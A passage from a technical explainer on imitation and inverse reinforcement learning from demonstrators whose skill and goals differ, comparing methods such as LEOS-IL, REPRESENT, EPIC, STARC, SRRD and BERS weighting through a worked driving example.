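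| Robot | Expertise | Best rival | LEOS-IL | GAIL, optimal records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.1–0.9 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1–0.9 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 0.1–0.9 | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 0.1–0.9 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant | 0.05–0.15 | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05–0.15 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 0.05–0.15 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
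| Walker2d | 0.05–0.15 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

The rivals included ILEED, which did poorly here, partly because the suboptimal actions came from a real policy and were not random.

LEOS-IL's estimates for these robots were almost exact with the wide range of expertise but too high with the narrow range. For Ant, the narrow-range estimates ran from about 0.15 to 0.25, although the demonstrators were still in the right order. Only 52% of the Ant actions that the classifier first labelled optimal were optimal, but step 6 raised this to 98%.

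In step 6, LEOS-IL treats a fixed share of the records as optimal, and these results depend on that share. Pan and colleagues set it to the true value, 50% in one test and 10% in the other, which a company would not usually know. When they raised it from 10% to 20% in the low-expertise test on Ant, the reward fell from 5,932 to 1,757. Setting it too low did little harm, so a low guess is safer than a high one.

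LEOS-IL needs the expert in step 5 because its classifier can sort the actions into two groups but cannot determine which group is good. This is because the model predicts exactly the same recordings if the two behaviours swap names and an expertise of 0.9 becomes 0.1. Pan and colleagues asked the expert about five actions and found that asking about one worked nearly as well, since the groups were usually so accurate that the expert's answer about any single action identified the good group.

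### Two speeding drivers and one careful driver

All these methods assume one true goal, and in most of their experiments the demonstrators fell short of it only because of noise or limited training. Suppose instead that three drivers provide equal amounts of data, and each pursues her own goal perfectly. Two always drive the hurried way, and one always drives the cautious way.

In ILEED's model, if someone departs from the policy taken as optimal, either she acts at random or that policy is wrong. With three ways to drive, random driving would produce each of the careful driver's actions with a probability of 1/3. Taking the hurried way as optimal fits better than taking the cautious way, because the model then has to treat only one driver as random instead of two. A policy that mixes the two ways fits worse than the hurried one. The best fit is a hurried policy with an expertise of 1 for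 both speeding drivers and 0 for the careful one, although she is as consistent as they are.

That score depends on the amount of data. If the careful driver had supplied more records than the other two together, she would score as the expert and they would score as novices. Kim and colleagues criticise likelihood methods for this dependence. If expertise varies between states, she can score as an expert on an empty road and as a novice near other cars, where her goal affects how she drives.

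IRLEED can represent the careful driver's goal, but only as a bias. If it recovers everyone's coefficients correctly, a squared penalty on the biases is smallest when the shared goal is the average of the drivers' goals, 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety. Her coefficients differ from the shared ones by 0.4, and the speeding drivers' differ by 0.2, so she appears the least accurate. With nine speeding drivers, hers would differ by 0.54 and theirs by 0.06.

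A company can avoid this problem by using only the sum of θ and ε. The sum is the driver's own estimated goal, and it stays the same when a constant is moved from one term to the other. For the careful driver, the sum is 0.2 and 0.8, which the company can compare directly with the target task. IRLEED is therefore more useful for estimating several goals than its ranking by accuracy suggests.

LEOS-IL would probably treat speeding and caution as its two behaviours, and the expert's answer would determine which is optimal. If the new route passes a school and the expert judges the actions with that in mind, the careful driver's expertise becomes close to 1, even though she is outnumbered. The question in step 5 then provides a little target evidence. But if the expert approves of short gaps because they show good control of the car, the careful driver scores close to 0. One answer also cannot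 distinguish between three goals. LEOS-IL would have to assign a steady driver's actions to either speeding or caution, although they belong to neither.

The method in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) needs more evidence of this kind. A person ranks 5% of the recordings, and the method learns how much to trust each recorded action, increasing trust in actions that help the learner's inferred reward reproduce the ranking. Its lead over the closest rival was significant on a real robot arm (p = 0.02), but in only one of three simulated tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that a careful demonstrator may score the same recording lower than an optimistic one, so the person ranking the recordings also needs to have the target's goal in mind.

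### A shared task with personal strategies

Two people can move a kettle to the same burner by pushing its body or by holding its handle. Neither is wrong, and a learner that scores one as unskilled will lose useful data. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, allow for this by splitting each demonstrator's reward:

reward of demonstrator *i* = shared task reward + *c*ᵢ × strategy reward of *i*,

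where *c*ᵢ sets how much her strategy counts. Their method, REPRESENT, first runs IRL separately on the recordings for each strategy, which gives a rough reward and a policy. It then adds more and more random noise to that policy and fits a smooth curve to the resulting decline in reward. This teaches it what worse performance looks like, so it can look beyond the demonstrators' own level. Finally, it trains one network for the task reward and another for each strategy so that their sums match the curves. A penalty keeps the strategy rewards small, which moves as much as possible into the shared part, and another term keeps the strategies distinguishable.

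Xue and colleagues tested REPRESENT on three simulated robots with two strategies each. The learned task reward had a correlation of 0.93 or more with the true one in all three, compared with 0.65 for the best rival in Hopper and 0.82 in HalfCheetah. The table gives the true reward that policies earned after training on each learned reward:

| Robot | Demonstrations, strategies 1 and 2 | Shared task reward | Strategy 1 reward | Strategy 2 reward |
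|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,198 and 1,588 | 1,692 | 1,316 | 2,893 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,243 and 1,173 | 3,540 | 3,930 | 3,861 |
| Double pendulum | 862 and 1,218 | 9,350.5 | 9,350.5 | 9,350.5 |

Every policy outperformed its demonstrations. However, training on the shared reward alone did not always give the best performance on the shared task. In Hopper, the policy for the second strategy earned 71% more true task reward than the policy trained on the task reward alone.

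The kettle task used human demonstrations recorded by the experimenters. The reward was minus the distance from the kettle to its goal, so scores closer to zero are better. The demonstrations scored −123 and −174, and the policy for the shared reward scored −106. Behavioural cloning did much worse, at −468 and −529.

In every test, the demonstrators shared a task by design. Xue and colleagues made the synthetic demonstrations by training policies on the true task reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from each other, which is almost exactly the structure REPRESENT is designed to find. They also gave REPRESENT the strategy used in each demonstration. They tried three strategies only in HalfCheetah, where the policy for the shared reward earned 2,901, compared with 3,540 when there were two strategies.

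Mathematically, a shared part always exists, because any set of rewards has an average, and each reward equals that average plus a remainder. The average is useful only if it describes something the demonstrators want. For one hurried and one cautious driver, it puts 0.5 on speed and 0.5 on safety, which leads to the steady way of driving. Both drivers would accept that compromise, since each likes speed and safety. But if one driver avoids collisions and another seeks them, as in Abbeel and Ng's simulator, their collision coefficients can cancel out, so the shared reward gives collisions no weight.

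Even when the demonstrators do share part of their reward, that part may leave out what the target task needs. If the new route requires cautious driving, the steady compromise earns 0.70 per step, while cautious driving earns 0.78. The missing information is in the cautious driver's strategy reward, which REPRESENT treats as style and separates from the shared reward.

### Signs of a different goal

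The most useful sign of a different goal is a consistent deviation in one direction. In the Boltzmann model, a less skilled driver's choices move towards chance but never beyond it. The erratic driver in the first table still chooses the hurried way more than half the time against either alternative, because she prefers it. The cautious driver chooses it 3% and 6% of the time, far less often than chance, and no amount of randomness added to a hurried goal can produce rates that low.

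Estimated coefficients can also help tell a different goal from a lack of skill. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* shows that differences in randomness between people scale all of a person's coefficients up or down in proportion. Coefficients of 8 and 2 for one driver and 1.6 and 0.4 for another therefore suggest that the drivers differ in consistency, while 8 and 2 against 2 and 8 suggest that they differ in goals. The ratio is unreliable when both coefficients are close to zero, because a driver who chooses almost at random reveals very little about what she wants.

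Higher stakes also help tell a different goal from a lack of skill, because they should make mistakes rarer and a conflict of goals more visible. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains that people in this model become more likely to choose the better option as the difference in reward grows. If the differences in speed and safety between the hurried and cautious ways doubled, the erratic driver would choose the hurried way 81% of the time instead of 67%, and the cautious driver would choose it less than 0.1% of the time instead of 3%.

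A company can also look for choices in which one option is better on everything. Suppose one way of driving averages 0.7 for both speed and safety and another averages 0.6 for both. The hurried and cautious drivers both earn 0.1 more per step from the better one, so their goals can't explain choosing the worse one. A driver with η = 10 picks the better way 73% of the time, and a driver with η = 2 picks it 55% of the time. A learner can use these choices as the calibration it needs to estimate η, as long as everyone likes both speed and safety.

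With enough people, a statistical model can estimate tastes and consistency together. *Preference heterogeneity in health valuation*, a study of how people in Peru value different states of health, classifies people by taste and, separately, by how random their choices are. *Guidance or Misdirection?* uses a similar model to test whether giving people feedback during a survey changes what they prefer or only how consistently they choose. This kind of model is meant to reduce the confusion between taste and randomness, but it can't be expected to eliminate it. A dozen drivers may also be too few to divide into such classes.

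None of these signs is conclusive, because a lack of skill can also push behaviour in one direction. Pan and colleagues point out that a demonstrator may consistently struggle with particular skills without acting randomly overall. The nervous driver, who wants to get there quickly but never dares to overtake, deviates just as consistently as the cautious one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that learners need richer models of bounded rationality than the Boltzmann model to infer people's preferences accurately. Vehicle limits can cause the same confusion. If the learner's description of the state leaves out the type of vehicle, the learner can mistake a van's top speed for the driver's preference when inferring the reward, a problem that *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* also describes.

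To tell these cases apart, the company has to remove the suspected obstacle. It can record the nervous driver on an empty dual carriageway, where she doesn't need to overtake anyone, and give the van driver a faster car. A driver who then speeds up probably had the hurried goal all along. If the driver still goes slowly, a cautious goal becomes the better explanation.

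## Measuring how far two goals differ

Suppose the company has estimated every driver's reward coefficients and has enough target evidence to estimate the new route's. It then has to decide which driver's goal is closest to the target. BERS uses the squared Euclidean distance, the square of the straight-line distance between two lists of coefficients.

That distance can put the drivers in the wrong order. The table compares three goals with a target that has a coefficient of 1 on speed and 0 on safety:

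| Coefficients (speed, safety) | Relation to the target | Euclidean distance | Half the distance after scaling both lists to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | Same preferences, larger numbers | 9 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | Unrelated | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| −1, 0 | Opposite | 2 | 1 |

The driver who wants exactly what the target rewards is the worst match by Euclidean distance, behind even a driver who wants to go as slowly as possible. The first driver's numbers may be larger only because her employer scores trips out of 100 instead of 10. Opposite goals can also be arbitrarily close together, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. For example, speed coefficients of 0.01 and −0.01 are only 0.02 apart.

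Scaling both lists to length 1 solves this problem, as the last column shows. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a half-distance of this kind and describes unrelated goals as about 0.5 apart, but its formula gives 0.71 for goals at right angles. The distance is 0.5 when the angle is 60 degrees, or when only one of the goals is indifferent between all policies.

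### Changes that leave the ranking intact

A good measure should ignore more than differences in scale. Skalse and Abate proved in earlier work that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states can turn one into the other.

Potential shaping gives each state a number, its potential Φ, and changes the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ as follows:

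new reward = old reward + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Suppose a car can drive from the depot straight to a customer or go by the ring road. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 on the ring road and 0 elsewhere:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to customer | 5 | 5 |
| Depot to ring road | 1 | 10 |
| Ring road to customer | 4 | −6 |

The ring road returns 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 before shaping and 10 − 0.9 × 6 = 4.6 after. The direct route returns 5 in both cases, so it is the better route under both rewards, even though the two lists of reward values are 13.5 apart by Euclidean distance.

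The rewards cancel out only at the right discount factor. At γ = 0.8, the ring road returns 4.2 under the original reward and 5.2 under the shaped one, so the shaped reward favours the ring road. Skalse and Abate prove that when a learner infers a goal from actions, any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can in the worst case put the inferred goal about 0.5 from the true one. In the example, with γ = 0.89, the ring road's potential would have to exceed 44 to change the route, far larger than any of the original rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate rewards might rule out such cases.

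Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose that overtaking succeeds half the time. One goal gives a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure, and another gives 0 for success and 2 for failure. The average reward for overtaking is 1 under both goals, so if the reward for staying put is 0.8, overtaking is better under both. On a wider road where overtaking succeeds 80% of the time, the averages become 1.6 and 0.4, and overtaking is better only under the first goal. Two goals that are equivalent on one road can therefore conflict on another.

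### EPIC and DARD

Instead of measuring the distance between rewards, the company could train a policy on each driver's goal and check how well it does on the target task. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this takes a lot of computation and cannot distinguish a wrong goal from a failure of training. It can also hide a disagreement between goals. If the target ranks three destinations A, B, C and a driver ranks them A, C, B, a car following either goal goes to A. But when A is closed, a car following the driver's goal goes to C, the target's last choice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) therefore classes measures that check only the best action as weak, and those that compare the whole reward structure as strong.

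Gleave and colleagues introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares rewards without training a policy:

1. Replace each reward function *R* with a standard version, *C*, that is the same for all its shaped versions.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen collection of steps, called the coverage distribution.
3. Take √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance.

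The standard version is

*C*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)],

where E is an average over random states *S* and *S*′ and random actions *A*. If shaping adds γΦ(*s*′) to the reward for entering *s*′, it also subtracts Φ(*s*′) from every step that leaves *s*′, so the second term falls by γΦ(*s*′) and the two changes cancel. The third term cancels the potential of *s* in the same way, and the last removes any constant. Using a correlation takes care of scale. The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a correlation of −1, which matches the half-distances in the first table.

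EPIC compares the rewards of steps, so its distance can be very different from one based on coefficients. After scaling to length 1, the hurried coefficients (0.8 and 0.2) and the cautious ones (0.2 and 0.8) have a half-distance of 0.51, which suggests that the goals have something in common. If the coverage distribution contains the hurried, steady and cautious ways of driving in equal shares, their rewards are 0.78, 0.70 and 0.42 under the hurried goal, and 0.42, 0.70 and 0.78 under the cautious goal. The correlation between these rewards is −0.81 and the EPIC distance is 0.95, so the goals are almost opposites. Both drivers like speed and safety, but on this road more of one means less of the other. If the only options were 0.7 on both features or 0.6 on both, the rewards would be perfectly correlated and the distance would be 0.

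A small EPIC distance limits the regret from optimising the driver's goal instead of the target's. Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16*K* × (size of the target reward) × distance / (1 − γ).

*K* is large if the optimal policies often take steps that are rare in the coverage distribution. Even with *K* = 1, a reward of size 1 and γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.05 only guarantees a regret of at most 8, while earning 1 at every step would return 10. With 100 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, the proof allows *K* to be as high as 40,000. The bound shows that regret approaches 0 as the distance does, but it is too loose to estimate regret at realistic distances. Its main advantage is that it also applies when road conditions change.

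The drawback of that generality is that EPIC's averages include steps no car can make, such as crossing the city in a tenth of a second, and a learned reward function can give such steps almost any value. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws next states from the environment's known *dynamics*, meaning the probabilities of where each action leads. In the paper's experiments, DARD reliably predicted how well policies would perform, as long as the dynamics did not change much between evaluation and deployment.

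DARD still depends on some impossible steps, because its last term goes from a state that can follow *s* to a state that can follow *s*′, and there may be no way to get from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues describe a loop of three states in which every policy earns nothing under either of two rewards, yet DARD puts the rewards a positive distance apart. They also note that nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD.

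### STARC and its two bounds

The STARC metrics (short for Standardised Reward Comparison) remove redistribution as well as shaping. In one version, called VAL, the learner picks any fixed policy, such as driving at random, and calculates its expected return *V*(*s*) from each state. It then replaces the reward for action *a* in state *s* with the average, over the next states *S*′ that the action can lead to, of

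*R*(*s*, *a*, *S*′) + γ*V*(*S*′) − *V*(*s*).

This measures how much better or worse the action is than what the fixed policy would do on average. The learner divides each of the two resulting lists by its length, then measures the distance between them.

In the driving example, choosing at random among the three ways earns 0.633 per step under either goal. Subtracting this average leaves 0.147, 0.067 and −0.213 for the hurried goal, and the same numbers in reverse order for the cautious one. Half the distance between the scaled lists is again 0.95. EPIC and STARC agree here because each action has only one outcome. For the two overtaking goals on the old road, STARC gives 0, which is correct because both goals rank all policies identically there. EPIC can fail badly in such cases. Skalse and Abate show that redistribution alone can turn any goal into two equivalent versions whose EPIC distance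 is arbitrarily close to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound. Let the range be the gap between the best and worst possible returns on the target task, and suppose the learner switches to a policy that the driver's goal rates at least as highly as the old one. Then

loss on the target ≤ *U* × range × distance,

and for at least one such switch,

loss on the target ≥ *L* × range × distance.

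*U* and *L* are positive constants that are the same for every pair of goals. The upper bound ensures that a driver whose goal is very close to the target's cannot mislead the learner much. The lower bound ensures that a driver with a distant goal would mislead it in at least one case. EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. Its bound is relative to the size of the reward, and that size can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same return.

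The theorems don't give universal values for *U* and *L*, so a distance of 0.2 can't be converted directly into a regret. The lower bound also concerns the worst switch, which a learner may never make. Speed coefficients of 0.7 and 1 are 0.13 apart on the three-way road, but both make the hurried way best, so optimising one instead of the other causes no regret.

Any two measures that satisfy both bounds agree up to a constant factor, but they can still rank a dozen drivers differently, so the choice between them matters. Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL when it measured length the same way as EPIC. VAL's correlation rose to 0.873 when they measured length and distance by adding up absolute values instead of squares.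 Changing how EPIC measures length and distance could reduce its correlation to 0.052.

These tests calculated regret from optimal policies, but real training falls short of the optimum. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found no such relationship for EPIC on larger tasks, in which language models wrote reward functions for simulated robots and revised them over five rounds. The average EPIC distance from the benchmark's own reward was about 0.2 to 0.3 on ten robot-arm tasks (0.65 for random rewards) and 0.3 to 0.45 on four simpler movement tasks (0.74 for random rewards). But the rank correlation between distance and the trained policy's benchmark score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the movement tasks.

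There are several possible reasons. The rewards were all much closer than chance, so the study provides little evidence about using distance to reject an opposed goal. The benchmark score also differed from the benchmark's reward. On the robot-arm tasks, the score recorded only whether the robot succeeded. Shaping can also make a reward easier to learn from, which EPIC is designed to ignore. A company should therefore not expect a small difference in distance to predict which of two broadly aligned drivers will be more useful in training.

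### Missing dynamics and missing steps

STARC depends on the environment's dynamics, but the learner doesn't have to know the transition probabilities. For VAL, the learner only needs to try actions and observe where they lead. If conditions on the new route differ from those on the old ones, these trials have to be run on the new route or in a good simulator of it.

Estimating the distance from samples can also inflate it. Skalse and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, using the full distance, which runs from 0 to 2. A shaped version of the true reward should have been at 0 but came out at 0.90. A reward with a second, less important target came out at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38 and the opposite reward at 1.71. These estimates are in the right order, so the company can use them to rank drivers. They would be misleading if the company set each driver's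 weight in proportion to closeness, because even a perfect match appears nearly halfway to the opposite goal.

All three measures also need data with good coverage of the steps that matter. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, illustrate the problem with a grid of 100 cells. EPIC includes steps between every pair of cells, at least 10,000 in all, but an agent that can move only to a neighbouring cell can take fewer than 400 different steps. The usual way of estimating EPIC adds up the available rewards but divides by the number full coverage would give, so missing steps distort the averages.

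One experiment measured how much missing steps distort EPIC by applying 1,000 random potentials to one simple reward. EPIC converts each shaped reward to a standard version, which should be the same for every potential. With full coverage it was, but its standard deviation rose to 2.84 with 33% of the steps missing and 7.36 with 77% missing, although the unshaped reward was only 1 per step. DARD's values varied less.

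Nyanhongo and colleagues' alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), uses seven averages where EPIC uses three. Five of them involve only states that follow one another under the environment's dynamics, so the recordings are likely to contain the steps they need. The other two can include impossible steps, but the extra terms are chosen so that the recordings usually contain at least some of the steps needed. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that SRRD is less vulnerable to shaping errors when few of the possible follow-on steps are missing.

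Nyanhongo and colleagues tested SRRD in settings that ranged from grid worlds to the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital records. Under SRRD, rewards from the same agent came out more alike, and rewards from different agents more distinct, than under EPIC or DARD. One test used the distances to identify agents from rewards that IRL had inferred, which is close to what a company with a dozen drivers needs. However, SRRD takes more computation than EPIC. With two samples of 1,000, EPIC needs on the order of a million operations and SRRD on the order of a billion. The comparison left out STARC because calculating its value functions can take about as much computation as training a policy, so it is unclear whether SRRD or STARC works better on sparse recordings.

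A BERS head can predict a reward for any step, including steps that nobody recorded, but its predictions may be least reliable for those.

Comparing whole drives avoids impossible steps. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores each trajectory under two reward functions and checks how far the two rankings agree. The hurried and cautious goals would rank the three ways of driving in opposite orders. This method needs no model of the dynamics and no trained policy, only a large and varied set of drives. But it is sensitive to luck. The two overtaking goals are equivalent on the old road, yet they rank a successful attempt and a failed one in opposite orders.

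### When scale carries information

The case against Euclidean distance depends on the scale of rewards being arbitrary. In the supply-chain experiment by Gimelfarb and colleagues, rewards are amounts of money. Each unit sells for 0.6, and sending a truck costs 0.03 on a cheap route and 1.50 or 3.00 on an expensive one. Every scenario uses the same currency, so two demonstrators' goals can't look different just because one is recorded in larger units.

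Euclidean distance even provides a guarantee in such cases. With linear rewards, the difference between two goals at any step is at most the length of the feature list multiplied by the distance between the coefficients. Adding this up over a drive gives

regret ≤ 2 × (longest feature list) × distance / (1 − γ).

STARC puts the goals with opposite speed coefficients, 0.01 and −0.01, at the maximum distance. The Euclidean distance between them is 0.02. With speed and safety between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, that distance implies a regret of at most 0.57, and the actual maximum is 0.1. If rewards are in pounds, following the wrong driver costs at most 10p. Skalse and colleagues argue that an absolute loss is uninformative because it depends on the scale of the reward, and that it should be compared with the total at stake. They are right when rewards are arbitrary scores, but a business whose rewards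 are profits has good reason to care about the loss in pounds.

Scale also matters because BERS trains the learner on the demonstrators' recorded rewards. Rewards recorded ten times too large would distort that training even if the demonstrator's preferences were perfect. If the units differ, the company can convert them to a common scale first. Dividing each driver's coefficients by their length is riskier when the estimates are small. If a driver's coefficients are 0.02 and −0.01, each with a standard deviation of 0.03, dividing by their length produces a goal that looks well estimated but could point in almost any direction.

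Gimelfarb and colleagues also prefer to compare rewards rather than *value functions*, which give the expected return from each state. Their reason is that adding a constant to every reward shifts the values by ten times that constant when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Their example does not support this well. As Gleave and colleagues note, adding a constant to every reward is potential shaping. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 per step is the same as giving every state a potential of −10. The bonus doesn't change how policies rank, so the distance should be 0. The Euclidean distance between coefficients is wrong here too. If one of the features always equals 1, two drivers who differ only by that bonus are 1 apart. If rewards stop when the car arrives, however, the bonus does change the goal, because it rewards slower trips. A factor of ten applied to every driver also doesn't change which driver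 is closest.

For other differences, it can be useful to compare returns, because they are sensitive to whether reward differences accumulate or cancel. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward difference of 0.1 in the same direction at every step adds up to 1, but one that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 adds up to only about 0.05. Regret depends on these totals, so a measure that treats both cases alike misses an important distinction.

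A better reason to compare rewards is that a driver's value function depends on her skill as well as her goal. The nervous driver and the hurried driver share a goal, but their returns are 4.2 and 7.8, so comparing values would make their goals look different. STARC's VAL version also uses value functions, but it calculates them for the same fixed policy under both goals, so the drivers' skill doesn't affect the comparison.

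## Turning estimated goals into demonstrator weights

Once the company has estimated how far each driver's goal is from the target's, BERS chooses weights to bring a mixture of the drivers' goals as close as possible to the target's goal. Simply weighting the closest drivers most heavily can give very different weights, because two goals that are each far from the target's can form a mixture that matches it.

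### The BERS rule

Let *a*ᵢ be the weight of demonstrator *i*. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The mixed goal is Σ*a*ᵢwᵢ, the weighted sum of the demonstrators' reward coefficients. If the hurried driver and the cautious driver have weights of 0.5 each, the mixed goal has coefficients of 0.5 on speed and 0.5 on safety, a goal that neither driver has.

The learner knows the goals only through their posteriors, so Gimelfarb and colleagues minimise the expected squared distance,

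E‖w_target − Σ*a*ᵢwᵢ‖².

This splits into simpler terms:

1. Write each list of coefficients as its posterior mean, μ, plus an error that averages zero.
2. The gap between the target and the mixture then has a fixed part, μ_target − Σ*a*ᵢμᵢ, and a random part made up of the errors. Squaring the gap produces a product of the two parts, which averages zero because the errors do.
3. BERS treats the errors as independent, so their variances add up. Multiplying an error by *a*ᵢ multiplies its variance by *a*ᵢ².

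The result is

expected squared distance = ‖μ_target − Σ*a*ᵢμᵢ‖² + Σ*a*ᵢ²vᵢ + v_target.

Here vᵢ is the total variance of demonstrator *i*'s coefficients, which comes from the posterior updates. The last term is the same for every choice of weights, so the rule omits it. The remaining terms are the squared distance between the estimated goals and a penalty for relying on demonstrators whose goals are uncertain.

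Because the penalty squares the weights, it tends to be lower when they are spread across demonstrators. If two drivers have the same estimated goal and a variance of 1 each, the penalty is 1 with all the weight on one driver and 0.5 with the weight split equally. This reduction is correct only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. If a flaw in the shared encoder gave both estimates the same error, the correct penalty would still be 1.

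To solve the problem, let M be a table with one column of posterior means per demonstrator, and let S be a table with the variances vᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The learner then has to

minimise −μ_targetᵀM*a* + ½*a*ᵀ(MᵀM + S)*a*, with Σ*a*ᵢ = 1 and every *a*ᵢ ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves exactly. Its size depends on the number of demonstrators, not the number of features or records.

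The penalty also makes the solution unique. Suppose the target values speed and safety equally, and a steady driver with exactly that goal joins the hurried and cautious drivers. Without the penalty, the learner can match the target perfectly by putting all the weight on the steady driver, half on each of the others, or any mix of the two. Positive variances make MᵀM + S positive definite, so the function curves upwards in every direction and has only one lowest point. If the three variances are equal, that point gives each driver a third, so the steady driver gets no extra weight for having the same goal as the target.

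The weights cannot be negative because BERS uses them as probabilities when it picks a demonstrator to train on. The lowest weight it can give a driver who wants the exact opposite of the target is zero, even though her goal shows exactly what to avoid.

### Four small examples

The examples in this table are new calculations and do not come from the BERS paper. Each goal lists the speed coefficient first and the safety coefficient second, and each variance is the total for both.

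| Situation | Target | Demonstrators' goals | Variances | Weights without penalty | Weights with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal better known | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.1, 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.71, 0.29 |
| Aligned but uncertain | (1, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 0.1 | 1, 0 | 0.68, 0.32 |
| Opposed pair | (0, 1) | (1, 1), (−1, 1), (0, 0.8) | 0.1 each | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0.26 |
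| No target evidence | (0, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 0.2) | 0.1 each | 0.04, 0.96 | 0.11, 0.89 |

Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 match the target exactly. But the learner is much less sure of the goal of the driver who cares only about safety, so the penalty moves some of her weight to the other driver. The mixture then misses the target slightly, but the expected squared distance between them (excluding the target's own variance) falls from 0.196 to 0.159.

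**Aligned but uncertain.** One driver's estimated goal exactly matches the target's, yet almost a third of the training goes to a driver with an unrelated goal. This makes sense for estimating the target's coefficients, because adding a precise but wrong estimate can reduce the expected error of a correct but imprecise one. It is harder to justify for choosing training data, because the variance measures how well the learner knows a driver's goal, not how useful her records are. The problem shrinks as records accumulate. If the aligned driver's variance falls to 0.1, the unrelated driver's weight falls below 0.05.

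Gimelfarb and colleagues say that the penalty prevents the weights from concentrating on a single demonstrator, which is usually but not always true. If the target is (1, 0) and two drivers have goals of (0.9, 0) and (0, 0) with variances of 0.01, the first driver still gets all the weight. Both goals fall short of the target in the same direction, so giving the second driver any weight increases the shortfall.

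One driver wants to be fast and safe, another wants to be slow and safe, and a third cares only about safety. The third driver's goal is the target goal multiplied by 0.8, so she ranks all behaviour exactly as the target does. Without the penalty, she gets zero weight, because the other two goals cancel out on speed and together match the target's scale as well as its direction. With the penalty, she gets 0.26, less than either of the others. Raising all three variances together moves the weights towards a third each, so her weight never exceeds theirs.

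BERS starts with a mean of zero for the target's coefficients. The mixture closest to zero is mostly the driver with small coefficients, so she gets nearly all the weight before the learner knows anything about the new route. Uncertainty about the target is a reason for caution, but it appears only in v_target, which the rule drops. Dropping it is algebraically correct because it adds the same amount to the expected distance whatever the weights are. As a result, though, the rule gives the same weights whether an estimate of zero comes from ignorance or from thousands of records. With the prior that BERS uses, v_target is infinite before the first target record, so the full formula would give an infinite expected distance for every choice of weights and no basis for choosing among them.

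The BERS algorithm avoids the most extreme version of this by taking its starting weights as an input and solving the programme only after the first episode. But the bias can persist after that episode because the prior keeps early estimates close to zero. Suppose the true target is (1, 0), so the driver with that goal is perfectly aligned. Without the penalty, she gets a weight of 0.13 when the target estimate is (0.1, 0) and 0.52 when it is (0.5, 0).

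### The weights are not a ranking

The weight that the quadratic programme gives a driver measures what she adds to this particular group. Gimelfarb and colleagues describe the programme as ranking the demonstrators by how well their goals fit the target, but in the example with the opposed pair, the best-aligned driver gets the lowest weight. If the driver who likes to go slowly leaves, the safety-only driver's weight rises from 0.26 to 0.89, although neither her goal nor the target has changed.

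The algebra shows where this comes from. Let gᵢ = μ_target − μᵢ be the gap between the target and driver *i*. Because the weights add up to 1, the quantity that BERS minimises is

Σ*a*ᵢ²(‖gᵢ‖² + vᵢ) + 2Σ*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ(gᵢ · gⱼ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of drivers. If every pair of gaps is at right angles, the second sum is zero, and each driver's weight is proportional to 1/(squared distance + variance). In that case, closer drivers do get larger weights, unless their goals are more uncertain. The second sum changes this. It lowers the total when two drivers miss the target in opposite directions, so both gain weight, and raises it when they miss in the same direction, so at least one of them loses weight.

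A company should therefore not report BERS weights as a measure of which drivers it can trust. The individual distances answer that question better.

### When a mixture of goals is useful

A mixture of goals can be exactly right for the new task. If two drivers have logged rewards for the same action in the same situation, a learner trained on both fits their average. With linear rewards, that average is the reward under the mixed goal.

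In *Transfer from Multiple MDPs*, Lazaric and Restelli (2011) prove a version of this for reinforcement learning. They pool samples from several source tasks in chosen proportions and bound the learner's error by terms that include the difference between the target task and the weighted average of the source tasks. A suitable combination can therefore work even when every source task is very different from the target.

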